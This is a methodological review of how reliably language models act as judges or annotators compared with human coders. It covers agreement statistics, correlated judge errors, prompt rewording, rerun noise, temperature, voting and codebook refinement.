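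### The same texts divide people and models

To find out where models and people disagree, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one of the three coders at a time. They called a text clear if the other two agreed about it and ambiguous if they didn't, then checked how often the models matched the coder they had set aside. In the higher-agreement studies, the models matched that coder on an average of 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the lower-agreement studies, the averages were 81% and 65%.

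These figures understate the contrast. When two coders disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third must agree with one of them, so on ambiguous texts the models were always compared with a member of the majority. Some of the "clear" texts were ones where the coder set aside had disagreed with the other two. After allowing for this, the models matched the people on roughly 93% of the texts that all three had labelled alike in the higher-agreement studies, and on roughly 90% in the others. An average model therefore contradicted three unanimous people on five or six texts in every 100. The models were most likely to be simply wrong on those texts, although the average includes several old and small models.

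The models also disagreed with each other more on texts that divided people. The chance that two randomly drawn models gave different labels was about 8% on texts where the people were unanimous and about 25% on texts where the people split. An 11-to-2 split among the 13 models would give roughly 25%, so even on these texts the models were usually far from evenly divided.

Five specialists with doctorates in political science each coded 20 texts from a study in their own area, ten on which the models had agreed most and ten on which they had agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Subject expertise evidently wasn't enough to produce consistent agreement on the texts where the models agreed least.

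The 165 crowd workers also disagreed more on contested texts overall across the 14 studies, but they consistently agreed with the three coders less than the models did. In the two studies that the specialists coded, the crowd workers agreed with each other only 60% of the time even on the easy texts. Specialists reading the same texts with the same codebook hardly disagreed, so ambiguity can't explain the crowd workers' disagreement, and lack of attention or training is a more likely cause.

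Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from the texts and the codebooks, and that a model's disagreement with a person shouldn't automatically count as the model's error. The evidence supports the second claim better than the first. A text can divide judges because both answers are defensible, or because its right answer is hard to find and everyone makes more mistakes. One study gives more direct evidence for their view: rewriting its codebook raised agreement among people and between people and most models.

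The human side of the comparison has several weaknesses. The three coders were the authors, who had an interest in the result. They did no joint training or pilot coding, and a trained team would probably have agreed more and set the models a higher standard. They also had to reconstruct the codebooks from the published articles, with drafting help from GPT-5.5, one of the judges they were testing.

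Nakamura and colleagues addressed some of this by repeating the exercise with detailed codebooks from three other projects. On party manifestos, their own alpha was 0.51, compared with 0.45 among the original coders. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached about 0.44 with those coders. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, which the codebook sorts into 12 categories, the two models reached 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the three authors reached 0.46. The models may have applied the long codebook more closely than the authors did, or the published data may have been in their training data.

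### Cases where people agree and models don't

Models that agree with people about as well as people agree with each other on political texts may not do so on other texts. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people and two small models used a 0–100 scale to score 300 answers to questions in five areas, including mathematics and writing. The correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.967. The correlation between a model's scores and the average human score was 0.275 for Llama 3 8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5 7B.

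Both models were consistent, with Llama giving the same score in all three attempts for 97.3% of answers and Qwen for 92.3%. But Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average, and its mathematics scores were almost unrelated to the human scores. Qwen did much better on mathematics, with a correlation of 0.51, but poorly on reasoning and writing.

A human correlation of 0.967 is very high for ratings of quality. GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, wrote all the answers, and many may have been so bad that people had little to disagree about. The judges are also small models from 2024, so the result can't be extended to current frontier models. It is still useful because one of the judges, Qwen2.5 7B, was also among the 13 models in the political science comparison, where it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. This suggests that the same model can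 be good enough to judge whether a text is about taxes but not whether an answer is correct.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), an older and broader comparison, found the same unevenness across 11 models and 20 datasets of human judgments. GPT-4o's ratings of recipe quality had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings, above the estimated human limit of 0.65. On two datasets about the safety of chatbot conversations, its kappa was below zero, while the human limits were about 0.3. The models' safety rules partly explain these poor results, because models sometimes refused such questions and the study replaced each missing answer with a random label. On most datasets with a known human limit, the models scored clearly below it.

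### When models agree with each other

Researchers often combine several model judges and treat their agreement as a sign that the verdict is right. Models may agree because they have all detected the same quality in a text, or because they have all made the same mistake.

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart by having three people and five models judge each of 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages on three predicates. The most checkable predicate was "task quality", which meant whether the answer met verifiable requirements.

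| Predicate | Two models | Two people | A model and a person | Estimated shared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

The first three columns of figures are average correlations between single judges. For linguistic acceptability, models agreed with each other exactly as much as people did, but a model and a person agreed much less.

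If models and people were all responding to the same quality, each with some random error of their own, the correlation between a model and a person would be the geometric mean of the other two, about 0.36. Dividing the actual correlation by this expected one is a standard correction in test theory:

$$\frac{r_{MP}}{\sqrt{r_{MM}\, r_{PP}}}$$

Here $r_{MP}$ is the correlation between a model and a person, $r_{MM}$ between two models and $r_{PP}$ between two people. The result, in the last column of the table, estimates how closely the models' shared judgement matches the people's. A value of 1 would mean the two groups were measuring the same thing. The models judged acceptable language fairly consistently, but the value of 0.58 means their shared judgement only partly matched the people's. Averaging more models would estimate that shared judgement more precisely but wouldn't bring it closer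 to the people's.

Mukherjee and colleagues also point out that it is a common mistake to compare a model's correlation with the average of several people to the correlation between two people. Averaged ratings are less noisy than one person's, so any judge can match them more easily. On task quality, a model's average correlation with one person was 0.42, below the 0.47 between two people. Its correlation with the average of all three people was 0.52, which would wrongly suggest that models do better than people if compared with 0.47.

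In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that judges of different designs often gave the same verdicts, including wrong ones. They compared Jev, which returns only probabilities for the permitted answers, with three inexpensive language models that can reason before they answer. On all seven sets of items with graded scales, these four judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. On the 84 errors about which Jev had been most confident, the language models repeated Jev's answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%). Independent errors would have produced about 50%.

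However, several people had rated 72 of the 84 items, and they had disagreed with each other on 62 of those. Many of the shared errors were therefore shared opinions on items that people disputed. The other ten of the 72 were confident errors on items where the people were unanimous, and these are harder to excuse. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions didn't mention. On essays by English learners, 36.3% of the human ratings were in the top two of five levels, while neither Jev nor any of the three language models put more than 4.2% there. Yet Perplexity's Decider, another model that returns only probabilities, came close to human accuracy on the same essays with the same level descriptions. Rao and Callison-Burch don't explain that result.

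### How much ten votes are worth

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the problem. If the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$, the average error rate of $n$ judges is only as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. They made ten judges from five small models with two prompts each and asked them which of two answers was better. The average correlation between errors was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes an even greater loss in its title.

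More accurate judges made more correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote among them was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single judge.

These calculations assume that the reference labels are correct. Suppose instead that 5% of the labels are wrong, and that each judge really errs on 3% of items, independently of the others. Each judge would then appear to be right about 92% of the time. The correlation between their apparent errors would be 0.59, even though their real errors are independent, because judges who correctly assess a mislabeled item are all marked wrong.

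Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and their estimate hardly changed. But they ran this test on the ten weaker judges, which were right only 63% of the time, and a few wrong labels matter much more when judges make few errors of their own. On a second dataset, about safety, the three strong judges matched only 71% of the labels, and the correlation was 0.60. Wrong labels alone could explain these results only if nearly a quarter of the labels were wrong. That would be a very high rate of mistakes, but it is less surprising if many labels recorded one of two defensible preferences.

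*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives an example in which an outside fact shows what the judges missed. A model had written a pitch to investors for a company selling after-school tutoring in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus scored it 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. Neither accounted for China's 2021 ban on for-profit tutoring of this kind. When the judges had to recall background knowledge before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini's score stayed at 9.9.

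Song and colleagues conclude more generally that agreement between judges often rests on surface features such as formatting and a confident tone. In their main test, asking for background knowledge lowered the average correlation between judges from 0.64 to 0.43 for one model's answers and from 0.67 to 0.53 for another's. But each judge also had to write its own scoring criteria in that test, so the judges may have agreed less only because their criteria differed. The tutoring example is better evidence of a shared mistake than the drop in correlation.

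### Error or a legitimate difference

When a judge contradicts a reference label, the judge may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or both answers may be reasonable, and error rates don't distinguish these cases. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found that models coding three sets of political texts misclassified the same documents far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A gap in the codebook could cause this as easily as a weakness the models share.

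Individual human labels, if researchers have kept them, help distinguish a model's errors from ordinary disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) examined models that label Arabic comments as sexist or not, using comments that three people had each labelled. Where the people split two to one, the models contradicted the majority 30% to 45% of the time. One of the three people, chosen at random, would contradict the majority on such comments a third of the time, so the models did little worse than the people whose labels they were supposed to reproduce. But one model also labelled many comments sexist when all three people had said they weren't, including religious advice about modesty and neutral debate on gender roles. Those cases look much more like errors, particularly as the model's prompt included the definition that the people had used.

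Three people who agree can still be wrong, because people can share a blind spot, as models do. A more demanding test is to have someone judge the disputed items again without seeing the original labels. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this for items that Jev or GPT-6 Astra had apparently got wrong, along with some that both had got right. About a fifth of the final human labels (36 of 183) didn't pick a single answer, because both answers were acceptable, neither was, or the annotator couldn't tell. The new labels still supported the conclusion that one judge was better than the other, so bad labels alone didn't cause the original gap.

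*JudgeProfile* (2026) asked model judges which of two responses was better overall and how the responses compared on particular attributes. Pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of the attributes when they chose the same winner and on 85.9% when they chose different winners. Most judges who disagreed about the winner had identified the same features but weighed them differently, like the judges of the two formal emails, so correcting how they read the attributes would not make them agree.

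*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found something similar when annotators labeled social media posts as hateful or merely offensive and highlighted the words that led to their decision. In 73.1% of pairs who chose different labels, the highlighted words overlapped substantially, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators seem to have relied on the same evidence but set different thresholds for hatred. The result is less conclusive than it looks, because even a careless reader will notice a slur in a short post.

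Asking the same judges again can help explain why they disagree. If people on both sides of a dispute change their answers a week later, they probably have no settled interpretation. If they keep their answers, they may interpret the description differently, or someone may be making a consistent mistake, as Llama does when it scores too generously. HealthBench has no repeat judgments by the same person, so nobody knows how many of its disputes reflect real differences in medical opinion.

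### Whether human labels should be the standard

Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a model against human labels for each new task before using it. Nakamura and colleagues also want people to code a sample first, and they would drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other. The two groups differ mainly over how to treat the disagreements that remain. Nakamura and colleagues reject the presumption that the human label is right whenever a model differs from it. Until someone has examined a disagreement, they would treat it as a sign that the text or codebook is unclear.

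Whether human judgment should be the standard depends on what the predicate is supposed to mean. Zhong and colleagues' 2022 definition makes human opinion the standard, so a model that consistently applies a different criterion for acceptable Hindi is wrong, even if it gives good reasons. But if a codebook states that a text counts as fiscal policy only when it mentions taxes or spending, a person who overlooks the word "spending" has made an error, and a model that detects the word is right. For "this answer is safe for the patient", the outcome for the patient matters more than either the physician's label or the model's.

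When human judgment is the standard, researchers have to choose whose judgments to use. In the datasets with graded scales that Bavaresco and colleagues tested, models agreed better with non-experts than with experts. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for evaluative language in TED talks. The models agreed best with a trained linguist, while 24 linguistics students, most or all of them non-native speakers of English, didn't reach high agreement with each other. The linguist worked alone, so nobody knows whether a second linguist would have given the same labels.

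The choice of human judges can change how accurate a model appears. On the easy texts that the political science specialists coded, models agreed with the specialists 90% of the time but with the crowd workers only 68% of the time. A researcher who had only the crowd workers' labels would have counted the workers' mistakes as model errors.

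## Rewording the question and asking it again

Like people, language models may give different answers to the same prompt (rerun noise). They may also answer differently when someone rewords the prompt without meaning to change the question (prompt sensitivity).

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two imaginary judges that compare response A with response B. Each picks A half the time overall. The first picks at random whatever the wording, while the second always picks A under half the possible wordings and always picks B under the other half. Repeating the same question soon shows that the first judge's answers vary, but the second judge gives the same answer every time and looks perfectly reliable.

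### Treating runs and wordings as judges

In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026) measure both problems with a method they first released in 2024. They run one prompt several times on the same texts, treat each run as a judge and calculate Krippendorff's alpha across the runs. They then do the same with several wordings of the prompt, treating each wording as a judge. They call both results Prompt Stability Scores.

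Suppose a model labels 100 texts for "mentions risk" and marks 50 of them yes. Running the same prompt again changes 4 labels, and running a reworded prompt changes 12 of the original labels. Both runs still mark 50 texts yes. Alpha is $1 - (199 \times 4)/(100 \times 100) = 0.92$ for the identical prompt and $1 - (199 \times 12)/(100 \times 100) = 0.76$ for the reworded one.

Barrie and colleagues mainly tested GPT-3.5, a model from the early days of ChatGPT, on 12 labelling tasks. When the prompt stayed the same, alpha was high over 30 runs for most tasks. The least stable task was guessing whether an American voted for Biden or Trump from a profile that left out party and ideology. Barrie and colleagues then used a paraphrasing program to reword the prompts, with results ranging from close paraphrases to garbled text. Even with fairly close paraphrases, alpha fell below 0.8 or fluctuated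 widely on several tasks, including judging the tone of news articles and identifying the issue a survey respondent cared about most. The tests cost about $158 in total, and for most datasets, only 2% of the texts were needed to see the same basic trends.

The score for rewordings also includes rerun noise, since some of the 12 labels in the example might have changed anyway. Suppose that, for a particular text, the model says yes with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under another. The chance that one run of each gives different answers is

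$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] + (p-q)^2$$

The part in square brackets is the average chance that two runs of the same wording disagree. Only $(p-q)^2$ comes from the rewording. In the example, if both wordings are equally noisy, about 4 of the 12 changes come from rerun noise and 8 from prompt sensitivity.

Feng and colleagues run each wording several times so that they can remove rerun noise from their measure of prompt sensitivity. They tested this correction by giving a model identical prompts but analysing the answers as if the wordings had been different, so the true sensitivity was 0. With two runs of each prompt, the estimate was 0.041 without the correction and −0.005 with it. The correction also changed how two judges compared. Qwen3.6 looked more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3 before the correction (0.025 against 0.019) but less sensitive after it (0.005 against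 0.018).

### Different answers to an identical prompt

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable word. Its answers can still vary occasionally, because the chips may round numbers slightly differently between runs.

When models sample their answers at random, as they ordinarily do, their verdicts can vary greatly between runs of the same prompt. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on identical prompts. When the models judged whether summaries were consistent with the original articles, alpha across the runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, the alphas were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the MT-Bench comparisons.

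Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair. Two runs chosen at random would disagree between 14% and 24% of the time. About a third of the questions got the same verdict in every run, but for 28%, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the most common one.

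Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so the average would probably be lower on a more varied set. The paper calls the evaluations identical but says that the order of the two responses varied at random between runs, so some of the flips may have been caused by the change in order.

Nakamura and colleagues tested yes-or-no predicates on single texts by running each of seven open models ten times, at temperature 1, on the texts from their 14 political science studies. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 11% of the texts that the three human coders had labelled alike and on 41% of those they had disagreed on. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 1% and 2%. Frequent changes can therefore reveal a borderline text, but a model may also give the same answer every time on a text that is borderline.

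### Five wordings of the same question

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, October 2026) reports a large test of prompt sensitivity on 12 datasets. Five models judged the texts using an original prompt and four paraphrases for each predicate. The temperature was almost zero, so repeated runs varied little. Agreement across five identical runs was 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, a score for several judges that is nearly the same as Krippendorff's alpha when labels have no order. Agreement across the five wordings was much lower.

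| What the model judged | Average kappa across wordings | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting (yes or no) | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| Specific (yes or no) | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| Understandable (yes or no) | 0.31 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| Quality (yes or no) | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Correct answer (1–5) | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| Supported by evidence (1–5) | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.90 |
| Same content as a reference (1–5) | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.54 |
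| Overall quality (1–10) | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.42 |

Annotators who received paraphrased instructions had a kappa of about 0.80. Subasic and colleagues conclude that models are far more sensitive to wording than people are. Several features of the study weaken that conclusion, especially for the yes-or-no predicates.

The paraphrases don't always mean the same thing. In one prompt the criterion is "understandable", and in another it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal explanation could be understandable without being easy, and Subasic and colleagues also suggest that adding "easy" may raise the threshold. One paraphrase of "interesting" is "captivating and interesting", which is a higher standard. Annotators who compared the prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average.

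The base rate may also make the yes-or-no results look worse than they are. On these tasks, the original wording matched the majority of the five wordings 94.7% of the time. If each wording departed from the majority on 5.3% of responses, independently of the others, any two wordings would disagree on about 10%. If 92% of the responses were understandable, kappa would then be about 0.32, almost exactly the reported average. With the same base rate, a kappa of 0.89 for identical runs would mean they disagree on fewer than 2% of responses. Rewording would still have a real effect in this example, but would change perhaps one label in ten. The paper calls yes-or-no tasks highly stable when it recommends which judgments to repeat with several wordings.

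The human figure of 0.80 is hard to compare with these results. The prompts marked for the human study ask for a rating from 1 to 5 of how much of a reference answer's content a response conveys, which is a more concrete task than deciding whether a response is interesting. The closest figure for the models is the 0.39 for "same content as a reference". Subasic and colleagues also say they "normalized" the human agreement scores to run from 0 to 1. If they converted the scores from a scale of −1 to 1, 0.80 would be an ordinary kappa of only 0.60. They report an alpha of 0.63 for the same people, although Fleiss' kappa and alpha should be close, as they are for the models.

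However, the comparison favours the models in one respect, because the human figure includes differences between people as well as between wordings, whereas each model was compared only with itself. Subasic and colleagues also cite earlier work in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, a much smaller drop than the models showed.

The study's best evidence of prompt sensitivity comes from judging correct answers. All five prompts for that task require the key information from the reference answer, mention numbers and dates, allow extra details and tell the judge to treat a possibility as a definite answer. Across these wordings, Qwen3-VL had a kappa of 0.20, while GPT-OSS-120B had 0.85. Differences in meaning can't easily explain Qwen3-VL's low score, because GPT-OSS-120B gave similar ratings under all five prompts. Part of the low score could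 come from ratings one step apart, because Fleiss' kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a complete mismatch.

Most of the five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, were old by October 2026. Subasic and colleagues argue that newer models have the same problem because GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 often disagreed about summaries, with a kappa of 0.25. That comparison measures agreement between two models, so it can't show whether GPT-5.1 would change its own labels if someone reworded the prompt.

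The very low temperature also matters. When Subasic and colleagues raised it to 0.7, agreement across identical runs fell from 0.89 to 0.39, about the same as the average agreement across wordings at the low temperature (0.40). A researcher who used the higher temperature and tried each wording once could easily mistake random variation between runs for sensitivity to the wording.

### Which labels change

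An earlier study from April 2026, *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, tested 20 wordings of the same task on two small models at temperature zero. The models sorted 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a person, a place or a number. GPT-4o mini was right 81% of the time with a prompt that began "Examine the meaning of the question", but only 55% of the time when asked what answer someone would expect. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 39% to 76%.

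The study found much less variation when models rated how true political claims were. It attributes this to the task, since checking claims depends on factual knowledge. However, the agreement measure gave partial credit for near misses on the six-level truth scale, so two ratings one level apart would count as 80% agreement. It gave no credit for mistaking one type of question for another. Some of the apparent stability may therefore come from the measure.

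Nakamura and colleagues changed their prompts more drastically. They included or left out each of six components, such as the definition of the topic, the classification rules and an instruction to reason step by step. This produced 64 prompts for each of their 14 predicates. Unlike paraphrases, these prompts differed in how much information they contained. The results show which texts most easily change label when the prompt changes.

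For six of the seven models, two prompts were roughly two to four times as likely to produce different labels for a text if the human coders had split on it than if they had been unanimous. In the studies with higher human agreement, for example, GPT-OSS-20B gave different labels under two prompts on about 4% of the texts where the coders were unanimous and 17% of those where they split. The threshold model predicts this pattern for small changes in strictness. The exception was Mistral 7B, which often gave different labels on both kinds of text.

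The texts that divided people made up 28% of the total, but for the other six models they accounted for about half of the disagreements between prompts (46% to 59%). The other disagreements were on texts that all three people had labelled alike. Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for these, although some may have occurred because a prompt lacked a rule that the people had.

### Instability that comes from scoring

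Some apparent prompt sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that automatic scoring often marks correct answers wrong because they are in an unexpected form. A program may accept only an exact phrase, for example, and reject a synonym. In multiple-choice tests, it may compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer options instead of checking the answer the model would write. Rewording a prompt can change the form of the answer enough to lower the score, even if the answer is still correct.

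One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged whether the written answers matched the reference answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, and the ranking of the models became much more stable. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable as the model judge, so careful rule-based scoring can work too.

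This is a strong case against many older claims about prompt sensitivity, but it applies better to average accuracy than to individual answers. In a human check of 300 questions, the answers to 73% were all correct or all incorrect across the 12 templates. For the other 27%, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was correct, even though the averages hardly changed.

Hua and colleagues also studied models answering questions with known answers. Their model judge only had to check whether an answer matched a reference answer, and they didn't test the effect of rewording the judge's own prompt. When one answer is a clear yes and another is a clear no on whether a text is formal, better scoring can't remove the disagreement.

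Formatting errors can still affect such judgments. For the survey question about the most important issue, agreement across runs and wordings rose sharply once Barrie and colleagues removed answers that lacked the required number. The same filtering made little difference when the model guessed votes from profiles without political information, so formatting was not the main problem there. Checking the raw answers first takes little effort and can avoid rewriting a predicate when the fault is in the output format.

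### What temperature zero, voting and averaging can fix

The usual remedies address different errors. The simplest way to see this is to suppose that a text has a correct score $\theta$ and that the model's score on run $r$ of wording $k$ is

$$y_{kr} = \theta + b + w_k + e_{kr}$$

Here $b$ is a bias common to every run and wording, $w_k$ is the effect of a particular wording and $e_{kr}$ is rerun noise. The wording effects and the noise average zero. If a researcher averages $R$ runs of each of $K$ wordings, the average still contains all of $b$, while the variance of the remaining error is

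$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{KR}$$

where $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_e$ are the spreads of the wording effects and the noise. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100 the bias is 10 points, the wording effects have a spread of 3 and the noise has a spread of 5.

| Method | Spread of the random error | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| One run of one wording | 5.8 | 10 |
| Ten runs of one wording | 3.4 | 10 |
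| One run each of ten wordings | 1.8 | 10 |

Asking a question once in each of ten wordings takes no more runs than asking it ten times in one wording, but it reduces the random error from the choice of wording as well as the error from run to run. But the wordings must all ask the same question. Averaging the answers for "understandable" and "easy to comprehend", for example, mixes two predicates.

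Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation between reruns, but it can make a model's answers depend more on wording. For example, a model might output "yes" for a borderline text 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. At temperature zero, it will always output "yes" under the first wording and "no" under the second. If the probabilities had been 90% and 70%, it would output "yes" under both. Lowering the temperature can therefore increase overall agreement between wordings while making them disagree more consistently on borderline texts.

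Feng and colleagues found this pattern when Qwen3.6 compared pairs of responses. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical runs disagreed fell from 35% to less than 1%, and agreement across wordings rose from 57% to 71%. Yet the part of the disagreement caused by wording rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. An uncorrected score would not have shown this change, because it would have been 0.055 at both temperatures. They found increases again with new items and new wordings, though the effect was smaller for Gemma 4.

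Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that temperature zero also makes judges less accurate. On the summary task, they compared it with taking the majority answer from three runs. Their accuracy figures give equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries.

| Model | One run, on average | Majority of three runs | No random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
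| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The losses from removing random choice are no larger than the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that removing it does harm. The gains from voting are more convincing, though still small. Llama's majority verdict was much less accurate than a single run of Qwen 3.

The number of votes needed depends on how close the question is. In Yagubyan's experiment, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% probability of matching the verdict from all 50 runs. Three runs would have been enough if every question had had the average flip rate of 13.6%, but a few close questions raised the number. When a model gives one verdict 55% of the time, a majority of 11 runs will give that verdict 63% of the time. For questions this close, reporting the split is more useful than collecting more votes.

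Averaging over wordings also seems to bring scores closer to human judgment. In the Prompt Lottery study, Subasic and colleagues found that scores from the original prompts correlated with human scores at 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 on three datasets. Averaging the scores from all five wordings raised the correlations to 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54. No single wording was consistently best, so searching for an ideal prompt would probably have helped less. They didn't compare averaging over wordings with averaging five runs of one prompt, which might have produced part of the gain.

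The paper recommends another method, which keeps a score only if more than half the wordings agree on it. Its correlations were higher, at 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55. But 41% of the items on graded tasks had no majority score, and dropping difficult items makes any judge look better. When averages replaced the missing scores, the method did better than plain averaging on only one of the three datasets.

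*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* reports that a majority vote over ten wordings raised accuracy by about 9% and cut the variation in agreement by 90%. The 90% figure may be too favourable. Two random groups of ten wordings drawn from the same 20 share five on average, so their majority votes would tend to agree even if the individual wordings were unreliable.

None of these methods removes a bias that every run shares. If a model judges a text correctly 40% of the time under every wording, a majority of 11 runs will be right only 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 runs about 2% of the time, so voting makes the wrong answer more consistent. Voting also doesn't remove a preference for the first of two texts unless the runs vary the order of the texts.

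A model may even give stable answers because it largely ignores the predicate. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, not the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench) tested this by reversing the grading criteria for 1,000 health conversations. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of responses from Gemma and 32.2% from Llama. The test assumes that every verdict should change, which is too strict, because a response that never mentions seeing a doctor fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". Mistral 7B also wrote the reversed criteria and may have got some wrong. Still, a judge that keeps its verdict on more than two thirds of responses when the criteria are reversed could score very well on a paraphrase test without applying the criteria properly.

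## Whether more precise criteria make judges agree

More precise criteria, unlike a paraphrase, are meant to change the question. They often make judges agree more, but whether the judges then agree on what the researcher wanted to measure depends largely on where the extra detail came from.

### "Mentions risk" in five stages

Suppose a researcher wants to know which companies acknowledge that their own AI could do harm. Judges who receive only the predicate "mentions risk" disagree about seven invented passages. The researcher then adds to the codebook in five stages:

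1. **A definition.** The text states or implies that the company's AI could cause harm.
2. **Rules of inclusion and exclusion.** Count what the company says itself. Don't count the views of outsiders or a denial that AI could cause harm.
3. **An example.** "Our speech recognition is less accurate for children" is a yes.
4. **Smaller questions.** Does the text describe an effect of the company's AI? Would the effect harm someone? Does the company itself recognise it? The label is yes only if all three answers are yes.
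5. **A rule for conflicts.** If one part of a passage qualifies, ignore the parts that don't.

| Disputed passage | Settled by | Label | Could the rule as easily have gone the other way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We test every AI model for bias before it reaches customers." | Definition ("implies") | Yes | Partly, because a stricter researcher could require a statement |
| "Our AI tools help banks detect fraud." | Definition | No | No, because the harm doesn't come from the AI |
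| "A shareholder proposal warns that our chatbots could spread false information." | Exclusion rule | No | No, because the study is about what companies acknowledge |
| "We see no danger that our AI will harm patients." | Exclusion rule | No | Yes, because a company that denies a danger has at least considered it |
| "Our translation model struggles with some dialects." | Example | Yes | Yes, because the researcher chose how serious a failure must be |
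| "AI will change many of our employees' jobs." | Nothing yet | Disputed | – |
| "A shareholder proposal warns that our chatbots could mislead customers, and we have hired a team to prevent this." | Conflict rule | Yes | No, because hiring the team acknowledges the problem |

When judges answer the smaller questions about the passage on jobs, they agree that it describes an effect of AI and that the company recognises that effect, but they disagree about whether the effect is harmful. The researcher could add a rule that changes to jobs count only if the text mentions job losses. Judges would then agree, but the study's purpose doesn't require that rule.

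The final codebook still contains the vague word "harm", so judges could disagree about whether a chatbot's dull answers count as harm. More precise criteria usually change which cases are borderline and reduce their number, but don't eliminate them.

### Which additions help

Nakamura and colleagues gave seven models 64 versions of a prompt and estimated the effect of each part. Explicit classification rules raised the models' average match with the three human coders by about 3 percentage points, more than any other part. A definition of the topic added only about 0.6 points. Both figures are averages over 14 predicates. A definition may add little when the prompt's rules already contain the same information.

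Examples can help more, but the effect varies by model. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had two models from 2024 score school essays that people had already scored. They compared three ways of presenting the rubric: all the criteria in one request, a separate request for each criterion, and separate requests with added context and three example essays. On one set of essays, GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores for word choice was 0.44, 0.45 and 0.55 respectively. Llama 3.1 70B's was 0.53, 0.55 and 0.51, so the added context and examples seem to have made that model slightly worse.

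Using more examples doesn't always reduce agreement. When Huynh and colleagues cut the examples in a whole-essay rubric from at least ten to three, GPT-4o's rank correlation on the same essays fell from 0.44 to 0.39. Rank correlation wouldn't show a constant difference in strictness.

Splitting a predicate gives judges more places to disagree. If two judges agree on each of three unrelated questions 90% of the time, they give the same three answers only 73% of the time. Their final labels will match more often than that, because one clear no can settle the label. Han and Kim (2026) found in *Agreement Without Alignment* that merely presenting rubrics for news summaries as lists of smaller criteria lowered alpha among five model judges from 0.58 to 0.56. Smaller questions still help find the source of a dispute, as with the passage about jobs.

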